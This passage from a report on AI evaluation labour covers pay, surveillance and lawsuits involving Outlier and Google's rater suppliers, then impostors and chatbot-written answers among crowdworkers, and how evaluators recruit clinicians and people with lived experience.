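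Support from other people is the hardest part to arrange for contractors. Many work alone under confidentiality agreements and could lose their next contract if they speak openly about distress. One worker in the AURA interviews compared talking about the work at home to exposing loved ones to "second-hand smoke". Pendse and colleagues point out that the agreements usually cover the weaknesses testers find, but may not cover how the work made them feel. They suggest that red-teamers from different companies could meet to talk about their feelings without revealing those weaknesses. In practice the two are hard to separate, since a tester who cannot sleep because of something a model wrote may need to describe it. A company could remove the doubt by stating in the agreement what workers may tell a therapist, a colleague or a partner.

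## Contract workers at Scale AI and at Google's suppliers

Breaks, opt-outs and frank feedback protect annotators only if they can use them without losing pay or their jobs. Workers at two large sources of human ratings say they often can't. One is Outlier, a platform run by the vendor Scale AI. The other is the suppliers that provide raters for Google's AI products, of which GlobalLogic is among the largest.

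### How Outlier assigns and pays for work

Outlier treats its workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task to write prompts, rank chatbots' answers or correct mistakes in fields such as coding, physics and mathematics. According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, Scale's reported customers include OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Some recruits are highly educated. AlgorithmWatch describes John, from Brighton, England, who saw an Outlier advertisement when he was about to start a PhD in literature and needed extra income.

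In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, several former Outlier workers explained how the system works. Newcomers take unpaid qualification tests, and someone who passes may still get no work. Each project has its own time limit. One worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects the limit was an hour, and a worker who went over it lost the task and the whole hour's pay.

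Red-teaming could be even riskier, because the same worker had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing otherwise. If the advertised rate is $30 an hour and a tester succeeds in three sessions out of four, the real rate is $22.50, and it falls further as the model gets safer. A tester with ten minutes left also has a strong reason to report a borderline response as a model failure. If unsuccessful sessions just expire, the developer may never learn how often testers failed to break the model.

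Other workers review the results. An expert in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked an answer down, and that managers discouraged appeals because it was "a numbers game". Another worker found in February that Outlier had suspended their account for breaking community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply. Three months later a friendly manager got the suspension lifted, and the worker concluded that software had flagged the account and nobody had checked it.

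### Schuster v. Scale AI

On 17 January 2025 six Outlier workers sued Scale and two related companies, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem, in a federal court in California. They say the work gave them nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and PTSD. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, their complaint alleges that workers often had to respond to prompts about how to commit suicide, build a bomb or murder someone. One plaintiff, a woman in Texas, says she had to find an image for the category of sex-related crimes and write questions about how to hurt the person in it. Another says that some of the questions she answered came from real people who wanted to kill themselves.

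The main legal theory is negligence, so the workers have to show that the companies owed them a duty of care and that breaching it caused an injury. They allege that the companies gave recruits no proper warning, ignored requests for the promised therapist, and retaliated against people who complained. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reports that the suit also alleges unsafe working conditions. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the workers claim moral injury as well as psychiatric illness.

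Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the companies could argue that some symptoms began before the job. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that possibility for moderators either. An employee could usually claim workers' compensation, which does not require proof that the employer was at fault. Independent contractors have no such insurance, so they have to sue.

Scale disputes the claims. It told AFP that workers receive warnings and have the right to stop, which is nearly the opposite of what the plaintiffs describe. The case may therefore depend on what recruits saw before accepting a project and what happened to those who turned one down. The plaintiffs want to represent all contractors who did such work for the three companies. Nobody has yet reported a ruling on their allegations.

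### McKinney v. Scale AI and the ABC test

A company misclassifies workers when it treats them as independent contractors even though they are legally employees. In California, only employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses. Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale through Outlier, sued over alleged misclassification in December 2024. A second pay suit and *Schuster* followed in January, according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*.

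McKinney said Scale had promised $25 to $40 an hour, figures reported in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), but that an algorithm reduced or denied payment when a project ran over its time limit. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by a law firm that represents employees, adds that Scale allegedly took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

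California's ABC test presumes that a worker is an employee. To overcome the presumption, the company must prove three things:

| Part | What the company must prove | Applied to Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A | The worker is free from its control, both in the contract and in practice | Scale allegedly monitored screens, set time limits and assigned projects without negotiation |
| B | The work is outside the company's usual business | Scale sells labelled data, and these workers label it |
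| C | The worker runs an independent business of the same kind | A freelance editor with other clients might; a student doing tasks in the evening does not |

The company loses if it fails any one part. The facts under Part A would have been disputed, and Scale could have pointed out that workers choose their own hours. The result under Part C would vary from worker to worker. Part B was probably Scale's biggest problem, because it applies no matter how little the company supervises its workers. Scale could have argued that it only runs a platform where clients and freelancers meet, but that is hard to defend because Scale sells the finished labels.

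A retired judge mediated a $12.5 million settlement before any court decided the question, and Scale denied liability. The settlement covers people who lived in California while working for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court gave it preliminary approval. Class members can normally object or opt out before a judge decides on final approval. Nobody has reported such a decision so far. If 10,000 people shared the fund equally, each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

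The law firm King & Siegel reads the settlement as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass the test. That seems likely, although the firm is looking for clients with similar claims, and companies also settle strong cases to avoid the expense of a trial.

Workers outside California get nothing from this deal. Chloe Agape, who worked in New York, filed a separate suit in May 2025. She says that within about eight months she did similar work for Scale as a contractor, then as an hourly employee and then as a salaried one. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale on the day she sued, Gazetteer SF reported.

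### Five privacy complaints in Europe

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a nonprofit campaign group in Vienna, asked European regulators to examine how closely Scale watches its contractors. It filed five complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four could reach different conclusions.

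noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000, but each complaint concerns one worker. The first allegation is that Outlier let outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, collect data about people while they worked. Researchers counted up to 19 trackers. The French complaint alleges that one of them logged cursor movements and typing, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The complaints also object to repeated scans of faces and identity documents, and say that Scale did not answer workers who asked for their data.

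Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in Outlier accounts. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so someone in a low-wage country can earn far more through a European account. Identity checks therefore also help evaluators, because a rating attributed to a German nurse is of little use if the rater is neither German nor a nurse. But the need to prevent this fraud does not explain why an advertising network should receive data from a worker's session.

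Scale has a separate screen-monitoring tool, which workers switch on themselves for certain projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined the company's notice about it. The tool takes an image of the screen about once a minute and can capture other tabs and private messages. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Workers may refuse to use the tool, but then they cannot do paid work on that project.

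For this tool, Scale's notice claims a "legitimate interest" instead of relying on consent, which requires regulators to weigh the company's business needs against workers' rights. That is probably the safer legal argument, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and someone who would lose paid work by saying no has little freedom to refuse. The regulators have not ruled on any of this.

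### The people who rate Google's AI

Many of Google's US raters are employees, so they have some of the rights McKinney was suing for, but their jobs are not much more secure. GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, has long supplied "generalist raters" to assess Google's search results. In 2023 it added "super raters" to review, edit and rewrite the output of the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. According to Outlook Business, the super raters included writers and teachers, and Goreja (2025) says many had advanced degrees.

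Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts the pay of GlobalLogic's raters at $16 to $21 an hour. Raters of Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, earned less at two other suppliers, Appen and Accenture, where pay started at $14 according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Benefits also differ between workers. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that the staffing firms often offer no paid holidays, and sometimes no paid sick leave, to people on the same Google projects.

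One rater at Digitive, a staffing firm, checks facts all day with five minutes for each task and feels like "a factory worker for knowledge". A colleague recalled a meeting where the man in charge of Google rating projects told workers to cut their times or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the contract. Another rater told the Guardian that she felt pressure to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured a patient reading them in a car after the diagnosis.

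Raters had been encouraged to skip specialised content if they lacked "critical expertise". In late 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that the union cites, Google told them to rate the parts they understood instead.

Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation, reposted by the sociologist Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, includes a general reply from Google. The company said that raters work for its suppliers, which assign them temporarily to give outside feedback. It said their ratings are among many combined data points that help it measure its systems, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. The ten raters who spoke to the Guardian had become disillusioned and complained of working in isolation from one another, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight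 Over Working Conditions*.

In August 2025, GlobalLogic and other Google suppliers dismissed more than 200 contract workers without warning. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, learned of his dismissal by email. "I was just cut off," he said in a report by HR Grapevine (2025). The only reason he received was a "ramp-down on the project".

Workers believe the suppliers made the layoffs to silence protests about pay and conditions. At least two have complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* adds that internal documents seen by Wired describe efforts to automate the rating with data the raters had produced. The two explanations could both be true, since a supplier that needs fewer raters can still choose to dismiss its critics first. But a reduced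 need for raters would also explain the layoffs without retaliation, and the complaints alone do not prove that retaliation took place.

### A union survey of US data workers

The most detailed figures on such jobs come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

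| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Median paid hours a week | 29 |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Have ever been under suspension | 31%, of whom 88% received no pay |
| Find the standards for keeping the job completely clear | 14% |
| Have health insurance from the employer | 23% |
| Get no mental health support from the employer | 62% |
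| Median time with current employer | One year |

The union was campaigning for GlobalLogic's raters at the time, and it used the survey to argue for new laws and the right to bargain. People with complaints were more likely to see the questionnaire and fill it in. The percentages therefore describe 160 people and cannot be applied to US data workers in general.

The report says that 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone except the 13% who said it never happens. In the detailed answers, 46% said it happens at least weekly and another 37% said at least once a month. The report's annual income figure of $22,620 may well be too high, because it multiplies the median wage by the median week and assumes 52 weeks of steady work in jobs where the work can disappear overnight.

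Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. A worker with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week, which comes to $13.59 an hour with three hours of unpaid waiting and $11.76 with eight. A rater at Telus in Missouri earned $14 an hour when the state minimum wage was $13.75, so even a short unpaid wait could push a worker like him below the minimum.

The answers on harmful content show how an opt-out can fail. Seven in ten respondents had to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most said they could decline such work or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying and animals being tortured said that opting out might leave no tasks. Only 1% of respondents had a limit on how long they spent on sensitive work. When asked what would help, 63% wanted paid wellness time and 35% wanted the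 right to opt out. The second figure may be lower because many already have that right formally.

### Workers who value the flexibility

Many respondents wanted to keep these jobs, but with better pay and conditions. A contractor on Google projects went back to working online after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse long-term symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or slept, because she could not afford childcare. Of the respondents, 34% had a disability. Some respondents had made friends with colleagues they had never met in person.

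Independent contractors in the survey reported a median of $20.50 an hour, about the same as full-time employees ($21) and well above part-time employees ($14.60). But 56% of the contractors received no pay for training, compared with 25% of employees, so the hourly figures overstate contractors' pay relative to employees'.

Companies can therefore reasonably argue that some people would lose out if every annotator had to work fixed shifts. But neither California's test nor employment in general requires fixed shifts. Part-time employees were the largest group in the survey, at 45%, and several workers at Telus described setting their own hours at home. The contractors mainly lack protection when work stops or goes wrong, and a company could provide much of that without taking away the freedom to work at night.

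### How insecure work can distort ratings

Google says it uses ratings to measure its systems. If so, raters' mistakes become errors in the measurement. Nobody has published a test of how many mistakes these workers make. The evidence consists of workers' accounts of the rules and pressures they face, so the effect on quality is an inference, and it is stronger for some pressures than for others.

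Time limits give workers the most direct incentive to rush. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, which is enough to watch less than 3% of it. At $14 an hour, someone who takes ten minutes is still paid for five, and so effectively earns $7 an hour. In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average task times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Skipping is better than guessing, but it can remove the longest and hardest items from a sample and so make the model look better than it is.

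Rushed raters will also miss errors, which does more damage when they miss a larger share of one model's errors than another's. Suppose one model gives wrong answers 10% of the time and another 20%. If raters catch half of each model's errors, the measured rates are 5% and 10%, half the true rates, but the ranking is still right. If the second model's mistakes are fluent and take longer to check, raters may catch only a quarter of them, and both models then have a measured error rate of 5%.

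Combining many ratings, as Google does, removes some errors and strengthens others. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that the majority is right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Suppose a false but convincing medical answer fools most people without medical training, so that each rater has only a 40% chance of spotting it. A majority of three raters is then right about 35% of the time, less often than a single rater, and adding more raters makes the result worse. Asking people to rate outside their field carries this risk. How much harm the 2024 instruction did depends on how Google used the results. A layperson can judge whether an answer about chemotherapy is clear and polite, but that judgment becomes misleading if Google counts it as evidence that the answer is correct.

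An example in the union's report shows how hard such judgments are. A rater in Arkansas, worried about the medical advice in the answers, said the model had suggested ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called this "completely false". But in a 2013 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology concluded from limited evidence that ginkgo extract probably helps. The rater overstated the case, and the model may have too. A neurologist would have given a more useful grade than a pass or a fail.

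Raters with too little time may also turn to the model they are rating. Lauzon said his managers told workers who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini" and move on within five minutes, rather than spend an hour on research. If a rater checks Gemini's answer against Gemini, the rater will miss errors the model makes consistently. This is one man's account, but the practice would undermine the main reason for using human raters.

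Fear can keep such problems hidden. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that three quarters of unusable work resulted from poor instructions, which changed several times in quick succession. Workers in that position are well placed to notice a bad rule, but they may be afraid to report it when they have just seen colleagues lose their jobs after asking for better pay. A Digitive worker with complex PTSD said the worst part of the job was having to keep quiet or risk dismissal "at any moment". That remark was about distress rather than instructions, so the link to rating quality is plausible but unproven.

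Insecurity could also make raters more careful, because those who fear suspension have a strong reason to avoid mistakes, and GlobalLogic reportedly expected 97% accuracy. But the threat works only if raters know what counts as a mistake, and 86% of respondents found the standards at least somewhat unclear. It also encourages raters to match the answer key even when the key is wrong. Vendors have the data to study these effects further. Telus, for example, grades its raters every week on quality-control tasks and could compare their accuracy under longer and shorter time limits.

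Losing experienced raters also introduces errors, though more slowly. Only 21% of respondents had been with their employer for more than three years. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging a model's accuracy, tone and grammar when her managers switched her without warning to unrelated tasks that changed daily. If the raters change between two versions of a model, part of any change in the score may come from the new raters. If they are slightly stricter, they can hide a real improvement. Evaluators can correct for this by having old and new raters grade the same items for a while, but not if the old raters lose their access overnight.

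## Finding qualified raters on crowdsourcing platforms

Researchers who don't hire through a vendor often recruit raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly from language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs, the most common purpose. The platforms deliver ratings quickly and cheaply, but it is much harder to verify that a rater is a nurse or has had depression.

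### Filters, approval scores and tests

A researcher posts a task, limits who can see it and sets a price for each completed submission. Prolific offers several hundred filters, including first language, ethnicity and employment. It verifies age and country of residence, but most other filters rely on what participants say about themselves. Participants cannot see which filters a study uses, so they have to guess what would qualify them.

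Researchers also set a minimum approval rate, often 95% or higher. This is the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted. A worker who makes mistakes can still have a high rate if clients don't notice them. The filter may also exclude few people. Researchers rejected only 0.5% of submissions in 2025, according to Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, so most workers probably have rates close to 100%.

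A screening test checks knowledge directly. To find doctors, for example, a researcher writes questions that a real doctor should be able to answer. People who fail receive a small fixed sum, which can be as little as $0.14, according to Prolific's *Finding the right participants*. For the main task, Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour.

### Why filters fail for rare groups

Suppose a platform has 10,000 workers, 1% of them are doctors, and 2% of the rest falsely say they are. A filter for doctors lets through 100 real ones and 198 others:

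share who are not doctors = (0.02 × 9,900) / (0.01 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 9,900) = 198 / 298 ≈ 66%

About two thirds of the people who pass the filter are not doctors, even though 98% of the non-doctors told the truth. The same rate of lying does little damage when the group is large:

| Group's true share of 10,000 workers | Genuine members | False claimants | False share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
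| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

A test helps if impostors find it difficult. If 90% of 100 doctors and 20% of about 200 impostors pass, 90 doctors and about 40 impostors remain, and the share of impostors falls from 66% to 31%. But impostors who paste the questions into a chatbot may pass as often as doctors, in which case the test would not reduce the share of impostors.

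In four studies on MTurk, Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, found that most answers to screening questions were honest, but that most participants in a study could still be impostors. Some workers lied because the study stated whom it wanted, and others because they had worked this out after an earlier rejection. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites another set of studies in which 24% to 83% of respondents were probable impostors.

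Hays, Qureshi and colleagues (2023) measured false claims directly by asking 6,832 MTurk workers whether they had either of two illnesses that do not exist (*Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*). All the workers had completed at least 500 tasks with a success rate of 95% or more, yet 15% claimed at least one of the illnesses. Those who did reported an average of 15 health conditions, compared with four among the others, so many of them may have ticked boxes carelessly rather than lied. They also took longer over the survey, 27 minutes on average against 19, so a check for rushed answers would have missed them. Hays and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the whole sample was careless or dishonest.

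In a later study, Kay (2025) gave workers pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". For over 96% of the pairs, MTurk workers who agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Selecting workers with high approval scores did not help in this study either, according to a summary by Prolific, which competes with MTurk.

Some of these workers misreport their location. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a co-founder of the rival platform CloudResearch. His team showed pictures to MTurk workers with a history of poor data, and 96% used Indian English names for the objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team also interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found MTurk accounts for sale on Facebook, similar to the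 trade in Outlier accounts.

### Workers who answer with a language model

A rater who really is a nurse can still have a chatbot do the task, which gives the evaluator a model's judgment instead of the human one they paid for. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise texts. Later work by the same group found that up to 24% of workers did so even after researchers asked them not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

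In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin posted the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk, requiring an approval rate above 98% on each. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. Four of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%) met these criteria. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants.

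Xu and Malkin also tried two remedies. On Prolific, they asked a separate group of 50 not to use AI, and suspected none of them of using it. That is encouraging, but a drop from four people to none could easily be chance. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% still seem to have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The block may have led some people to give useless answers instead of AI-written ones.

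Researchers are not very good at spotting AI use by crowdworkers. Of the 100 crowdsourcing researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 had noticed it. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower, with a median of ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed admitted that they, too, had used generative AI to answer the survey.

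### Agents that need no person

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI agent that can complete surveys by itself. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. It also imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying undetected on a platform that checks identity and tracks accounts over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of these critics works for Prolific and another has advised it, but their first objection is fair. Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show how many are in use.

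Two teams have tried to count the AI agents answering online surveys. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a team led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave AI-detection tests to respondents on seven platforms. The table compares their results with those of the drone survey.

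| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using a language model | 8% | 83.7% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Respondents who failed AI-detection tests | 6% | 40% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The second row overstates the number of agents, because 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person also failed the tests. If ordinary workers fail at that rate, about 4% of the Prolific respondents were not human, and fewer if online workers are less attentive than the verified group. The third row depends on a detector that Prolific has not let outside researchers examine. In a trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*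 (2026). Westwood replied that nobody can verify the result without access to the tool, and he pointed to the company's financial stake in it.

MTurk did far worse than Prolific on every measure. Gordon's team also found that differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance, and that most of the automated respondents resembled old-fashioned scripts. These figures may not hold for long; Gordon told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

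### What Prolific does about it

Prolific relies mainly on keeping bad accounts out. It invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass the entry checks, so about 7% get in. Applicants must show a government identity document and record a live video selfie, which Prolific later repeats without warning. These checks make it harder to sell an account or run several, but they cannot verify that the account holder has a medical degree or wrote the answers unaided.

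For AI-written answers, Prolific offers an optional "authenticity check" that looks for behaviour such as pasting text and switching tabs. The company says the system detects 78.9% of AI-written responses and that a flag is correct 98.7% of the time. The second figure cannot hold for every study, for the same reason that job filters fail for doctors. Prolific's own audits suggest that under 1% of participants use AI help. Take 10,000 responses, 100 of them AI-written, and Prolific's stated false-positive rate of 0.6%:

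share of flags that are correct = 79 / (79 + 0.006 × 9,900) = 79 / 138 ≈ 57%

More than four in ten flagged workers would then be honest. If the rate of AI use is 8%, as in Xu and Malkin's small sample, about 92% of the flags would be right. The true rate is uncertain. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, roughly a third said they had used a language model for open-ended answers at least sometimes. Mistaken flags matter to workers because researchers act on suspicion. Among the 44 researchers who noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment.

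The authenticity check is also a poor fit for much evaluation work. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises against using it for tasks that involve outside research, very short answers or no free text. Examples include looking up facts and clicking "safe" or "unsafe". A separate bot check covers clicks, but it is designed to detect software controlling the browser, so it could miss a person who gets an answer from a chatbot on their phone and clicks it.

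### Recruiting clinicians

Doctors and nurses have credentials that a platform can check. Prolific sells access to "domain experts", who take skills tests and submit their qualifications for review (Prolific's *Domain Experts*). It checks clinicians against official registers, including the General Medical Council's in Britain and the National Provider Identifier (NPI) database in the United States, according to Prolific's *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation*. A register is useful only with an identity check, since anyone can copy a real doctor's details. An NPI is an identification number, not a licence, so a careful evaluator would also look up the state licence.

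These experts are expensive. Prolific recommends starting at $100 an hour for healthcare professionals, and one of its job adverts for clinicians lists expected pay of about $130. The advertised work can also require up to an hour without interruption, which is hard to fit into a hospital shift.

Researchers often pay less and do their own screening. *ALFA* (2025) trained models to ask patients better follow-up questions and needed health workers to judge the results. The researchers filtered Prolific for US physicians, nurses, pharmacists and paramedics, then set four test questions worth five points in total. Of the 40 people who responded, 12 passed by scoring more than two points. The paper gives the jobs of nine: four nurses, two pharmacists, two physicians and a medical assistant, which was not one of the jobs in the filter.

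The 28 who failed may have been telling the truth, because a real nurse or paramedic may not know the answer to a doctor's question. The test was also fairly easy to pass by luck. With five options per question, someone guessing at random would pass about 10% of the time, so about four of the 40 would have passed if they had all guessed.

*ALFA* paid the health workers $20 an hour. They made 724 judgments to check the project's multiple-choice questions. At three minutes each, that would take about 36 hours and cost $724 at this rate, or about $3,600 at the rate Prolific recommends for clinicians. The lower rate may help explain why only two physicians passed.

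In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), doctors recruited through Prolific received $2 for a diagnosis task, plus ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers settled for only 20 people per group because few on the platform qualified. They excluded anyone whose unaided accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, because these people might have lied about their qualifications. This check removes unqualified people who guess but can miss those who use a chatbot. In a study comparing doctors with a model, it would also inflate the doctors' scores by excluding the weakest real doctors.

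*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) recruited a larger group of 159 people by filtering Prolific for healthcare jobs and fluent English. In this benchmark, clinicians talk to a simulated patient who hides fears or money worries. Prolific tells researchers to expect 40–50% of eligible people to respond, so a study of this size needs a pool of about 320 to 400 eligible people. About 42% of participants were general doctors without a specialty, and 65% had one to five years of experience. The youngest was 20, younger than almost any qualified doctor, though some participants may have had other health jobs.

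The clinicians dealt with the patient's main worry better than any of the five models did. If a few of them were impostors, real clinicians would probably have done even better, so impostors don't threaten that conclusion. Impostors would be a bigger problem if the participants' answers had been used as the answer key, because every model would then lose marks for disagreeing with an impostor.

### Recruiting people with lived experience

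Evaluators usually have to rely on self-reports to find people who have had depression, because no register lists them. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) used Prolific to recruit 20 people who reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and had turned to language models for support. In interviews, the 11 men and nine women, aged 21 to 62, compared the models with human counsellors. Because all of them had chosen to use a chatbot for help, the sample leaves out people who never trusted one, and probably most of those who gave up after a bad experience.

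In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025) had 17 people with lived experience of depression try a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants cared about privacy, personalisation, emotional support and help in a crisis, among other things. A clinician who checks only whether the advice is medically sound could miss some of these.

Platforms put a low price on knowledge gained from personal experience. Prolific's list of domain experts has categories for languages, programming and healthcare, but none for lived experience. At Prolific's minimum rate, 20 one-hour interviews with people who have this knowledge would cost as little as $160 in pay, compared with $2,000 for 20 clinicians at $100 an hour. An evaluator can pay more, but higher pay gives people more reason to lie about whether they qualify, as it does with clinicians.

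False claims distort a sample more when the condition is rare. If 10% of workers have had depression and 2% of the others falsely say so, 15% of those who pass the filter are impostors. For an illness that affects 1% of workers, the same rate of lying makes 66% of them impostors. Impostors can also bias the results. Physician's Weekly reports on a study that used photographs to check claims of diabetes and chronic pain. People whose photographs looked inauthentic reported worse physical and mental health than genuine patients. A panel with many impostors could therefore give an exaggerated picture of what patients suffer, and perhaps of what upsets them.

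Participants cannot prove they have depression with a photograph. A researcher could ask for a prescription or a doctor's letter, but participants would have to show a stranger their medical records for a few dollars. Milder checks are also intrusive. A King's College London protocol for spotting false participants in health and care research suggests asking for a postcode and sending the reward by post, because impostors have tended to prefer electronic vouchers. Someone who hides an illness from their family may not want it sent to their home. Strict checks can therefore drive away the people a study most needs, and NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns that excluding too many respondents can distort the findings.

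Even a panel of genuine patients is usually too small to speak for everyone with the illness. Suppose a chatbot's phrase would badly upset one in 20 people with depression. The chance that a panel of 17 includes none of them is:

0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42

The panel would often approve the phrase, and each member would be right about their own reaction. Asking members to judge how others would react helps only if they can imagine experiences unlike their own. Someone with mild depression may know little about psychosis or a suicide attempt.

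The work can also bring back the trauma that qualifies a person to do it, as the distress of the Korean testers suggests. A rater who once attempted suicide may have to read dozens of replies to suicidal users, alone at home and for an evaluator who knows them only by an account number. Kim and colleagues turned away volunteers with signs of trauma. This screening protects people, but in a test of crisis advice it would exclude some of those who know most about crises.

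### Clinics, charities and community groups

Clinics can recruit raters with a verified diagnosis without sharing medical records, because staff already know their patients' diagnoses. Staff can also advise patients against taking part when they are unwell, and follow up afterwards. But clinics reach only people in treatment, who may find it hard to refuse a request from those who treat them. Ethics approval can also take months, whereas a platform can deliver answers the same day.

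Charities and community groups can reach people who never received a diagnosis or who distrust doctors. A group can also negotiate pay and working conditions for its members and comment on the instructions before anyone reads a disturbing output. But its most active members are likely to be more confident and better informed than most people with the condition, and a group that campaigns on an issue may favour volunteers who share its views. Finding enough volunteers need not be difficult, since Kim and colleagues found far more than they needed through online communities. However, an open invitation online can attract impostors, so the King's College protocol includes questions about a participant's employer and role.

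An evaluation of self-harm advice could combine these routes. A charity could recruit and support 10 or 20 people to help write the grading rules and judge the hardest cases, while clinicians with verified licences check the medical facts. Raters from Prolific could grade the less disturbing replies, where it would matter much less if a rater had misreported their medical history.

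## HealthBench: 262 physicians write the grading criteria

OpenAI avoided the platforms' screening problems by working directly with 262 physicians on HealthBench, a medical benchmark it released in May 2025. The physicians had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties.

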